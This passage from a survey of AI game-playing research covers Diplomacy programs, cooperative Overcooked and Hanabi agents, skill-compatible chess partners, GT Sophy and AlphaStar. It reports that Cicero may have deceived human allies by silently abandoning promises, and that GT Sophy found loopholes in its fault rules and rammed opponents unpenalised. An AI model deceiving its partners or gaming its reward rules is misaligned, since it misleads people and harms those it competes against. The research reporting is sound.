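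When nobody wins outright, researchers usually score a player by squaring that player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of the squares for all players. If the survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the leader scores 100/250, or 40%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11%, which is below average. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1%.

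DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, sound self-play leads towards a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play gives no such guarantee when players must cooperate. Suppose two allies can attack in the north or the south and succeed only if they choose the same place. Copies of a program may all learn to choose the north and succeed every time, but if human players customarily attack in the south, the program will fail with every human ally. Two DORAs from separate training runs could not cooperate well either, and each scored below 8% among six copies of the other.

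A Diplomacy program that started from human games and then improved by self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. But self-play can gradually pull such a program away from human conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore penalized departures from human play throughout training.

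Their program, Diplodocus, must account for the other players' choices when it estimates Q. On each turn it simulates many rounds in which every player's policy follows a version of the formula above, and it updates the values after each round. This version has an extra temperature term that shrinks towards zero over the rounds, so it approaches the original formula. The program draws λ for each player from a range, since some people follow custom more closely than others. It then picks its own move with a very low λ, usually 0.0001, so that it plays mostly to win while still predicting humanlike play from the others.

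Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot. BRBot had been trained to do as well as possible against an imitation of human play. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The rankings cover the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

| Participant | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
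|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Diplodocus-High beat DORA's average by 14 percentage points, or 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. This is good evidence that learning from people helps a program play with them. Its lead over BRBot was only 0.7 standard errors, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The evidence for the penalty itself comes more from games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29% and BRBot averaged 18%.

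Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. This is a small sample, but it concerns what a human ally might value, which the scores do not measure. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the method to the cooperative card game Hanabi, and also keeps the human policy fixed so that training cannot drift away from it.

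### Cicero and its allies

Full Diplomacy lets players negotiate in private. Meta's program Cicero, published in 2022, negotiated in ordinary English. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then organised 24 games of their own, with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games. It would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. Its strategy was clearly strong, but conversation may have contributed little. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centres, while the best form of communication gained about 0.2, which the researchers could not distinguish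 from no gain.

Whether Cicero deceived its human allies is disputed and depends partly on what counts as deception. *The Washington Post* called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". Cicero plans a set of moves and then writes messages to fit them, so a promise can match Cicero's plan at the time. If Cicero later finds a better plan and doesn't tell its ally, the promise becomes false. Someone who defines deception as an intention to mislead might excuse this, but Wongkamjan and colleagues count it as deception because the ally still acts on a false belief.

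People who played with Cicero marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Among messages between people, players suspected 162 lies and senders admitted to 45, but only 5 were both suspected and admitted. The players also knew that Cicero was playing and could usually identify it by the end of a game, which may have made them more suspicious.

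The researchers also compared players' promised moves with their actual ones. A detector flagged broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of messages between people. However, about half of the flagged cases were false alarms, and the detector missed 29% of the real ones. It could detect only broken promises about particular moves, not betrayals of a general alliance. The results are evidence against the view that Cicero lied unusually often, but they do not show that it was honest.

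Cicero wrote fluent English and had a winning strategy, but people did not trust or follow it as readily as a human ally. By their own account, they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to other people. They changed their plans after 10.9% of its suggestions, compared with 21.1% of suggestions from other people.

### A team game in which the imitator plays alone

Diplodocus and Cicero were designed partly to win, which could explain their unusual behaviour. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a program that only imitated human players. The test used the Xbox game *Bleeding Edge*, in which two teams of four fight each other and compete to collect power cells. The program was a network trained on 7,907 hours of human play. It learned to predict from a sequence of 128 screen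 images which buttons the player would press and how they would move the joysticks.

The researchers then compared broader habits, such as whether a player attacked or ran from a nearby enemy when both were possible. People varied considerably, but the program nearly always ran. When playing a character called Daemon, people spent about 56% of their time with allies, while the program spent about 70% of its time alone.

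The experiment's design makes the difference in variety less surprising. The human data came from 123 people, each with at least three games as Daemon, while the 116 "AI players" were one-minute runs of a single network that had no information about whom to imitate. Giving the network a player's identity or style, much as Maia-2 is given a rating, might have produced more variety. The researchers also stopped training before the network had seen all its data once, and they describe the network as a proof of concept.

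The network's solo play is harder to explain, since the average person mostly played with allies. Small errors in imitation may add up. If the network turns slightly too late, it loses sight of its team, and the screen then shows a situation in which people often do play alone. Sharma and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result does show that a network can learn to predict button presses and still miss a habit as obvious to teammates as playing together.

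### Why likeness is not enough

A program that imitates people perfectly could still be bad for those who play with it, because it would reproduce their blunders, their grudges and their habit of leaving a losing game early. A beginner who trained only against a copy of another beginner might never see why a favourite opening fails. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), which classifies 84 groups of chess studies, treats human-likeness, playing strength and how well people and programs complement each other as separate things to measure, so a high score on one is not evidence about the others.

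Human-regularised play has the same limitation. In its formula, Q is a move's value to the program and the penalty depends on how unusual the move is, but no term measures whether the move helps anyone. Diplodocus used its model of people to raise its own score. The same kind of model can serve other purposes, such as simulating a weak partner for training or providing a more natural opponent, but whether people enjoy or learn from the play still has to be tested separately.

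Predicting human mistakes well can make a program harsher on its opponents. Suppose a chess program can play a quiet move worth 0 or set a trap worth −0.1 against the correct reply and +0.8 against any other. Ordinary self-play programs assume the correct reply and choose the quiet move. If a network like Maia predicts that 60% of players rated 1100 will fall for the trap, the trap's average value against them is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.44, so a program that maximises its result will set the trap.

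McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict whether a person is about to blunder. They used 182 million human blunders, defined as moves that lower a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and 272 million other moves. They suggest using the network to tell players which positions are likely to be difficult for them. If it gave a student a 60% chance of falling into a trap, a coach could choose that trap as the next lesson.

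## Playing alongside weaker partners

A program gets better results with a partner who can follow up its moves. Chess players who copy an engine's move often can't carry out the plan behind it. A model of weaker players could help a program choose moves that its partner will handle well, just as it could help find traps for an opponent. Self-play doesn't provide such a model, because every partner in training is as strong as the program and has the same habits.

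### What a program learns from partnering itself

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain the problem with two small games. In the competitive game, the program picks a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score, and the program picks the branch that gives them 8 each if its partner replies well. If the partner replies badly, they each get 1, the lowest score in the game.

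Suppose the cooperative game also has a safe branch that pays 5 whatever the partner does. If the partner replies well with probability p, the risky branch is worth

8p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 7p

The risky branch averages more than the safe branch's 5 only if the partner's probability of replying well, p, is above 4/7, or about 57%. Late in self-play p is close to 1, so training favours the risky branch. With a person who replies well half the time, the risky branch averages 4.5, so the safe one is better.

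Even a strong partner can fail if it hasn't learned the program's conventions, as happened with the Diplomacy program DORA. In the card game Hanabi, some programs that were trained together learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning programs from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other.

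### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to measure the problem. Two chefs share a kitchen and have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The game has five kitchens. Some are so cramped that the chefs block each other, and in one of them neither chef can make a soup alone.

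The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained a network to imitate the people in one set, then trained a cooking partner to score as highly as possible when playing with this imitator. In the tests, a second imitator, trained on the other set, stood in for an unfamiliar person.

Programs trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves. They scored far lower with an unfamiliar partner that imitated human players, and struggled to match the score that another imitator achieved with that partner. The program trained with a human model did much better. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the imitator cooked less efficiently than the self-play programs, but a program trained with that same imitator scored much higher.

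The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. The program trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play programs in most kitchens, and the difference was statistically significant in some. The model was useful even though it predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the second imitator. However, when the researchers gave an inaccurate human model to a program that planned its route step by step, the program could get stuck and score much worse than one that assumed an ideal partner.

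*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes more basic failures in Carroll and colleagues' programs, including the one trained with a human model. Even in the simplest kitchen, if a person left plates on several counters, the programs might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. About 16 games per kitchen couldn't have included many of the odd things people do.

Later researchers therefore trained programs with a wider variety of simulated partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which learns to cooperate with partners that follow different conventions. In a test with 25 people, the average score was higher with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner. This is weak evidence that CoMeDi cooperates better than a human, since the p-value was 0.045 and the researchers had tested four programs.

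In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They first trained a pool of partners by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, and kept some copies from early in training that still played badly. The partners had different habits. When holding an onion just below the right-hand pot, some usually walked left and others went up to the pot. The researchers then trained a new program to cooperate with the whole pool and to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which depends partly on the partner's next action.

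Seventy-three people played short games in two kitchens with this program and five others. Teams scored highest with the new program, and people also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Four of the other five programs had trained in these kitchens, while the new program had never played in them. All six partners were programs, so the study doesn't show how the new one compares with a human partner.

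A program can also raise the score by ignoring what its human partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup. A program trained only with efficient onion cooks ruined the person's tomato soup. The researchers recommend including simulated partners with inefficient preferences in training, so that the program learns to go along with them.

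### Chess with a partner who may move next

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues asked whether a chess program could give up some strength to become a better partner. They call a program skill-compatible if a much weaker player can take over at any point and still do well. They tested this in two formats, both played between two teams with one strong and one weak player each.

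In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult. In hand-and-brain chess, which people also play for fun, the strong player is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak player, the "hand", then chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often chooses inferior moves because they suit a weaker hand.

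All the weak players were simulated. Most were copies of the Maia trained on games by players rated around 1100. The opposing team's strong player was Leela, which the researchers estimate played at about 3050 Elo in their set-up. They built partners to compete with it in three ways:

- **Tree** adds AlphaZero-style search to Maia. It looks ahead using only Maia's own move probabilities and evaluations, so it considers the continuations that a player like Maia is likely to choose.
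- **Expector** calculates an average over what might happen next. In tag-team play, it considers the four equally likely combinations of who will make the next two moves and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand-and-brain play, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
- **Attuned** is a version of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia, so that its evaluations take account of Maia's mistakes.

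A simplified example shows why averaging matters. Suppose a sacrifice gives an 80% chance of winning if the strong player makes the follow-up move and 40% if Maia does, while a quiet move gives 70% and 66%. Leela chooses the sacrifice because it evaluates moves as if strong play will follow. But if a fair coin toss decides who makes the follow-up move, the average chance of winning is 60% for the sacrifice and 68% for the quiet move.

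The table shows the share of points won, counting a draw as half a point. In the two team formats, every strong player had Maia as its partner and faced a team of Leela and Maia.

| Strong player | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | about 56% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
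| Maia, as a control | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

By the Elo formula, Expector's team was about 119 points stronger than Leela's in tag-team play, although Expector itself was about 315 points weaker than Leela in ordinary chess. The last column shows that the new programs didn't win by being better chess players. The Maia row tests whether a weak player does better with an equally weak partner, and it does much worse.

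When the researchers trained the Attuned program's policy on Leela's moves alone, leaving out Maia's, its score against Leela in ordinary chess rose to 36.5%, but its tag-team score fell to 52%.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

A strong player can improve its team's results by making the game easier for its own partner or harder for the weak player on the other side. Hamade and colleagues separated these effects by measuring how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning, in percentage points.

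In tag-team games, Expector lost an average of 1.37 points per move and Leela 1.16. But Maia lost only 3.37 points per move as Expector's partner, compared with 4.21 as Leela's, which more than made up for the extra points Expector sacrificed in its own moves.

To measure tricking, the researchers compared the opposing Maia's average loss on its next move after the strong player moved with its average loss after the strong player's partner moved. This comparison matters because the two teams faced different positions, and the team that was ahead had more to lose. By this measure, the opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more after a move by Expector than after a move by Expector's partner. With Leela as the strong player, it lost 0.27 points less after Leela's move than after the partner's.

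The effect of helping appears later, because an opponent moves before the partner does. Expector reduced its partner's loss by 1.88 points when Leela moved in between, and by 0.61 when the opposing Maia did. Leela's helping effects in the same games were 0.12 and 0.30 points. The researchers think Expector helped less when the opposing Maia was about to move because it chose moves that set a trap instead.

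One version of Expector chose moves only to trick the opponent and won 62.5% of points. Another chose moves only to help its partner and won 57%. Helping alone was therefore enough to beat Leela's team, but a high tag-team score partly measures how well a program exploits weak players.

Tree's success in hand-and-brain chess owed even less to helping its partner. Maia's moves were slightly worse with Tree's instructions than without them, and Tree gained by leading the opponents into mistakes. When Tree steered Maia away from the piece it would have moved, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same. Tree's 60% score is therefore little evidence of whether it would suit a student who wants a partner to guide them to better moves.

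The programs also depended on having an accurate model of their partner. Expector scored 66.5% with the Maia it was designed for, but 53% with a Maia trained on players rated 1900. In tests with 23 networks that each imitated one Lichess player, Expector used a generic Maia of similar strength as its model. Its median score was 53.3%, and its lead over Leela's team was statistically significant for 18 of the 23. With a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the 1100 Maia, its score fell to 44%, which suggests that a partner's playing style matters as well as its strength.

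The study didn't test any of these programs with people. The closest later experiment is in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025). In it, 21 members of a chess club played hand-and-brain chess with a Maia rated 1500. Before each move, the person chose whether to be the hand or the brain. Each team played one full game against a computer opponent rated close to the person's level.

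The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. People nevertheless rated their trust in Maia at 3.0 out of 6 and their satisfaction at 2.7. Some lost confidence after one bad move, and one became convinced that Maia was deliberately playing badly. Others found it useful to have the program name a piece because this narrowed their choices.

These people played with Maia, which imitates human players and wasn't designed to help a weaker partner. Their ratings ran from 400 to 2200, so Maia was much stronger than some of them and much weaker than others. Nobody played the same opponent without Maia, so the 13 wins don't show how much it helped.

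### The score and the partner people prefer

Hanabi is well suited to studying what people like in a partner because players have little to judge a partner by except how that partner plays. Players try to build stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards.

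In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and others found that people preferred a partner that followed hand-written rules to one that had learned by playing with other programs. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) also reports that people regarded rule-based programs as better teammates, although learning programs had slightly overtaken them in performance. The rule-based programs' hints were easier to understand because the rules came from the way people play.

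Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight programs. Each person played four games with one program and four with another, without knowing which programs they were. The researchers discarded the first game with each as practice. They paid participants a dollar for every point of their average score, which gave them a reason to want a partner that scored well.

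This time some learned partners received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. These programs used off-belief learning, which is meant to prevent private codes. In the simplest form of the method, the program treats a hint only as information about the cards, so "red" means the cards are red. The 2021 result therefore reflected how earlier programs had learned, and people don't seem to object to learned partners in general.

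A team's score was a poor guide to which partners people preferred. Excluding a program that played at random, the correlation between a team's average score and the person's teamwork rating was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. People gave low ratings to the two programs that cooperated best with a wide range of other programs.

Visible mistakes may explain part of the difference. People could press a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the card plays they marked, the program already had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. Programs that more often discarded cards they could tell were playable also got lower ratings. But the study included only eight programs, which differed in many other ways, so it can't show how much removing these moves would improve people's opinions.

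If scores don't capture what it is like to play with a program, researchers have to ask players directly. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires for this purpose, developed using three studies with 409 participants. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based program and a learned one.

### Giving a program the norms people follow

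Off-belief learning avoids conventions that people don't share. Another approach is to identify shared conventions and build them into the program. Yang, Liu and colleagues tried this with a simple crossing game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (July 2026). One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the driver's score is −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

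The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people and compared those that went smoothly with those that didn't. They found three principles behind successful rounds:

- **Predictability.** It soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers measured uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the estimated chances that the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first or they collide. If all three are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.58. If the chances are 90%, 8% and 2%, it is 0.54.
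- **Complementary priorities.** One player pushes ahead and the other gives way. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for complete self-interest to 90° for complete altruism. In smooth rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. A lower total means that both are rushing, and a higher one that both are holding back.
- **Awareness of advantage.** The player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. The car also goes first somewhat more often from an equal start, since its driver has less to lose in a collision.

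They then wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. They made three more networks for comparison. One copied the model when it was given only a description of the game, another when it was told to work out the other player's intentions before deciding, and the last when it was told to put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first.

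Twenty-four new people played 18 rounds with each network. With the network based on social norms, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the basic network and 43% higher than in the earlier games between people. The people also scored more with it than with any other network, averaging 68 points, so the program was not gaining at their expense.

The fourfold figure overstates the effect of the norms. Scores can be negative, so a few collisions can bring an average close to zero and make any ratio to it large. The norm-based network's combined score was only 12% higher than the cautious network's, so avoiding collisions alone could produce most of the improvement over the basic network. The comparison with human pairs is also imperfect because different people played in the two experiments.

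In a further test, each network played against a copy of itself, and those without the third principle scored worse. Two identical programs may both push ahead or both wait, and a difference in starting position gives them a way to decide which goes first. Networks that only imitated human rounds also did worse than the norm-based one. Those trained only on the smoothest rounds did worse than those trained on a wider selection, probably because the smoothest rounds didn't include people recovering from a bad start.

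The participants thought they were usually playing with other people, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a partner they knew to be a program. It also measured points rather than how considerate or pleasant people found the program.

### Whether the team beats its better member

A person may do well with a program and still score less than the program would alone. Researchers therefore distinguish augmentation, in which a person with a program does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which they do better together than either does alone. If P stands for performance, H for the person and A for the program, Ciancarini and Pareschi write these as

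augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose a person wins 40% of points against some opponent, a program wins 80%, and the two together win 70%. Augmentation, measured against the person alone, is 30 percentage points, but synergy, measured against the better of the two alone, is −10. The person does better with the program's help, but someone who only wanted to win would let the program play alone.

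*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from many experiments, most of them outside games. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (no synergy).

Chess is the usual counterexample. In 1998, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult engines during the game. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments open to people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although the best programs were already superhuman.

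This is good evidence that a well-run team could beat the engines entered in those tournaments. It is weaker evidence of synergy, because a tournament doesn't compare a team with the same engine playing alone on the same computer. Some teams also used several engines, so part of their advantage may have come from combining programs rather than from human chess judgement. Engines have since become much stronger, so little can be inferred from these results about whether a person could improve on today's Stockfish.

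Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated teams that each paired a Maia trained on games by players rated 1900 with a version of Leela that didn't search and was about equally strong. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" decided between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish.

| Player or team | Share of points | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% | |
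| Maia alone | 40.0% | |
| Team managed by Stockfish, looking one move ahead | 47.8% | +7.8 points |
| Team managed by Stockfish, best result at any depth | 50.1% | +10.2 points |
| Team with a manager trained on game results | 54.4% | +14.4 points |
| Team with a manager that could simulate all the players | 79.9% | +39.9 points |

The trained manager was given only the position, not the suggested moves, yet it chose better than Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated each move as if a strong player would continue the game, while the trained manager had learned from games that Maia and Leela continued. So choosing well between two partners depends partly on knowing their weaknesses, as Expector's results also suggest.

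The positive figures leave out the manager's own ability. Stockfish at a search depth of 15 would have won 94% of points against the same opponent if it had chosen its own moves. Measured against Stockfish playing alone, the team it managed had a large negative synergy. The last manager in the table isn't a practical option either, since it could simulate the opponent's replies.

Synergy between Leela and Maia declined as Leela got stronger. When the gap in strength was smallest, both Stockfish and the trained manager produced some synergy. At larger gaps neither did, and only the manager that could simulate every player identified moves by Maia, the weaker player, that were worth choosing. It rarely chose Maia's moves, which suggests that a few decisions accounted for most of the benefit.

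A person working with a much stronger engine has the same difficulty. If good and bad overrides matter equally, overruling the engine helps on average only when the person is right more than half the time, which becomes less likely as the engine improves. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite research on chess tournaments in which, once strong engines were involved, ordinary playing skill became less useful and skill at choosing and configuring engines became more useful. The human partner may therefore still contribute by preparing the engine well, even if it would be best to leave the moves to the engine.

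## What the human opponent gets from the game

Losing to a program is a bad result in the game, but whether it is bad for the person depends on why they were playing. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Someone who only wanted a golf ball in a hole could carry it there by hand, but golfers accept rules that make the task harder because those rules make golf possible.

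The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on Suits in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) by distinguishing achievement players from striving players. An achievement player wants the win itself or something it brings, such as money. A striving player temporarily takes up the aim of winning in order to enjoy the struggle. The two may behave identically during a game but respond differently to an offer of secret lessons that would let them beat their usual tennis partner every week. The achievement player has every reason to accept, while the striving player may refuse because the matches would no longer be close.

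Suppose two striving players each value a close game at 6, and the result adds 1 for the winner and takes 1 from the loser. The result is zero-sum, but the winner ends up with 7 and the loser with 5, so both are better off than if they hadn't played. Each can therefore try hard to win without acting against the other's interests. If one player is so much stronger that the struggle is worth only 0.5 to the other, the loser ends up at −0.5. If a close game carries a prize that makes the winner gain 10 and the loser lose 10, the loser ends up at −4.

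Professionals also have more at stake, since they may lose ranking points or invitations along with the game. Organisers can reduce the damage by paying players to take part. When the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz in 2006, he received 500,000 euros for playing and would have received another 500,000 for winning. Consent also matters, because Suits's definition requires a voluntary attempt, and someone who unknowingly faces a program hasn't chosen that obstacle.

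In *Competition as Cooperation* (2017), Nguyen argued that for competition to be good for both sides, the game's design and social setting have to be right, as well as the players' attitudes. When the opponent is a program, its designers control much of the design and setting.

### Etiquette on the racetrack

Unlike a chess player, who can hurt an opponent's position only by making legal moves, a racing driver can also knock an opponent off the track. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a program that Sony AI trained to race against the best players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Human judges called stewards penalise unsporting driving, but their rules are vague and their decisions depend on the circumstances. GT Sophy received data from the game on when two cars had touched, but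 not on who was at fault.

Ten times a second, the program received a weighted sum of up to eight rewards and penalties. The researchers set the weights by hand for each track.

| Term | What the program gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Gained the distance covered along the track, or nothing while off the course |
| Off course | Lost the time spent off the course multiplied by the square of its speed |
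| Wall contact | Lost the time spent touching a wall multiplied by the square of its speed |
| Tyre slip | Lost more the further its tyres slid away from the direction they pointed |
| Passing | Gained the distance it made up on each nearby car, and lost any distance it gave up |
| Any collision | Lost a fixed amount, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-end collision | Lost the square of the difference in velocity when it hit a car in front |
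| Unsporting collision | Lost a further fixed amount for contact that it had probably caused |

For the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, the researchers dropped the tyre-slip penalty, used plain speed in the off-course penalty, and added the penalty for unsporting collisions.

With only the progress reward, the program learned to follow a fast car rather than risk overtaking it. The passing term fixed this. If the program goes from 10 metres behind a rival to 3 metres ahead, it gains 13, and if the rival then retakes the place, it loses 13. Two cars therefore gain nothing by repeatedly swapping places, whereas the CoastRunners boat gained points by circling the lagoon.

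The collision penalties took much longer to get right. In *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022) report that the first versions of the agent lost reward for every collision, so they braked too readily near other cars and gave way when someone approached. A version with very large penalties pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove round alone.

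The researchers next tried to penalise the program only for collisions it caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a network to judge fault, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every set of rules had loopholes that the program found and used to hit opponents without a penalty. About a week before a match against leading players in July 2021, it was ramming cars out of the way and blocking aggressively. Expert drivers at the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, warned that organisers would disqualify the program.

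Suits used "cheat" for a player who pursues the goal but breaks the rules, and "trifler" for one who keeps the rules but doesn't pursue the goal. Changing the penalties alone moved the program from one extreme to the other. The version that raced had a small penalty for any contact, which closed the loopholes, and larger penalties for clear offences. It didn't become timid again, which MacAlpine and colleagues attribute to better driving skill and better training opponents.

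Self-play alone would have prepared the program badly for racing people. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the program would, and a program that has raced only against itself may then hit the car in front. The researchers therefore trained it against a mix of its earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers. Versions trained against the built-in drivers alone caused many collisions. Versions trained against aggressive opponents avoided other cars and became uncompetitive, presumably because contact had been likely whatever they did.

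Four copies of GT Sophy raced as a team against four of the world's best players. The people won 86–70 in July, and an improved program won the rematch 104–52 in October. In the October race at Sarthe, the program's team received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which team was more sporting, but the program's conduct was far better than the behaviour that had alarmed the test drivers.

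The reward function was only part of the reason the program raced well. Versions saved during the same training run behaved slightly differently, so a committee chose among them using race results, collision counts and the opinions of test drivers. At Sarthe, the researchers also used one version for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one after that. Even so, the leading copy of the program collided with a human driver at the first chicane, fell to last place and recovered to win.

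### Limits on speed and view

Even a polite contest is unfair if one side can see or do things the other can't. This was the main complaint about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. Scientific American reports that critics said the matches weren't fair.

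A human player sees one part of the map at a time and must move a camera to see the rest. AlphaStar received information about the whole map at once, except areas the game hides from every player. It also gave orders directly, so it could never misclick.

DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, and the averages looked reasonable. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what each player was doing during their fastest five seconds. MaNa reached a rate of 615 actions per minute early in the game, mostly by switching back and forth between workers and a building. AlphaStar reached 495 during a battle that probably decided the game, and most of its actions were precisely timed combat orders.

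Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. The players' five-second peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa could not confidently identify any above 450 that consisted only of useful combat orders. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concludes that speed probably influenced the results substantially, but that it is hard to say how well AlphaStar would have done without this advantage.

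A former semi-professional player commenting on the forum version of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* thinks the complaints are misguided, because skill at StarCraft consists of working out the right actions very quickly. This is a fair point about thinking speed, but it doesn't cover the ability to click in exactly the right place eight times a second, which good judgement can't give a person.

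DeepMind changed the conditions before AlphaStar's next test. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the game's designers had human physical limits in mind, and that removing them changes the nature of the game. In Suits's terms, the limited speed of human hands is one of the obstacles that make StarCraft what it is, although it isn't in the rules.

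DeepMind (2019) says it set the new limits with help from TLO, one of the professionals AlphaStar had beaten. The program now had to use a camera. Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft II AI Is Now Better Than 99.98% of Human Players* gives the other limits as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds and a delay of 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting on it. That action limit equals 264 per minute, about half of AlphaStar's earlier peaks and within the range that Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. The comparison is rough because the two counts treat repeated actions differently.

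The limited program still reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. A limit that is fairer to people can also make the program stronger. In a simplified experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that raising the limit on actions made the program weaker. They suggest that, with the higher limit, it spent its training perfecting the control of individual units instead of learning a variety of strategies.

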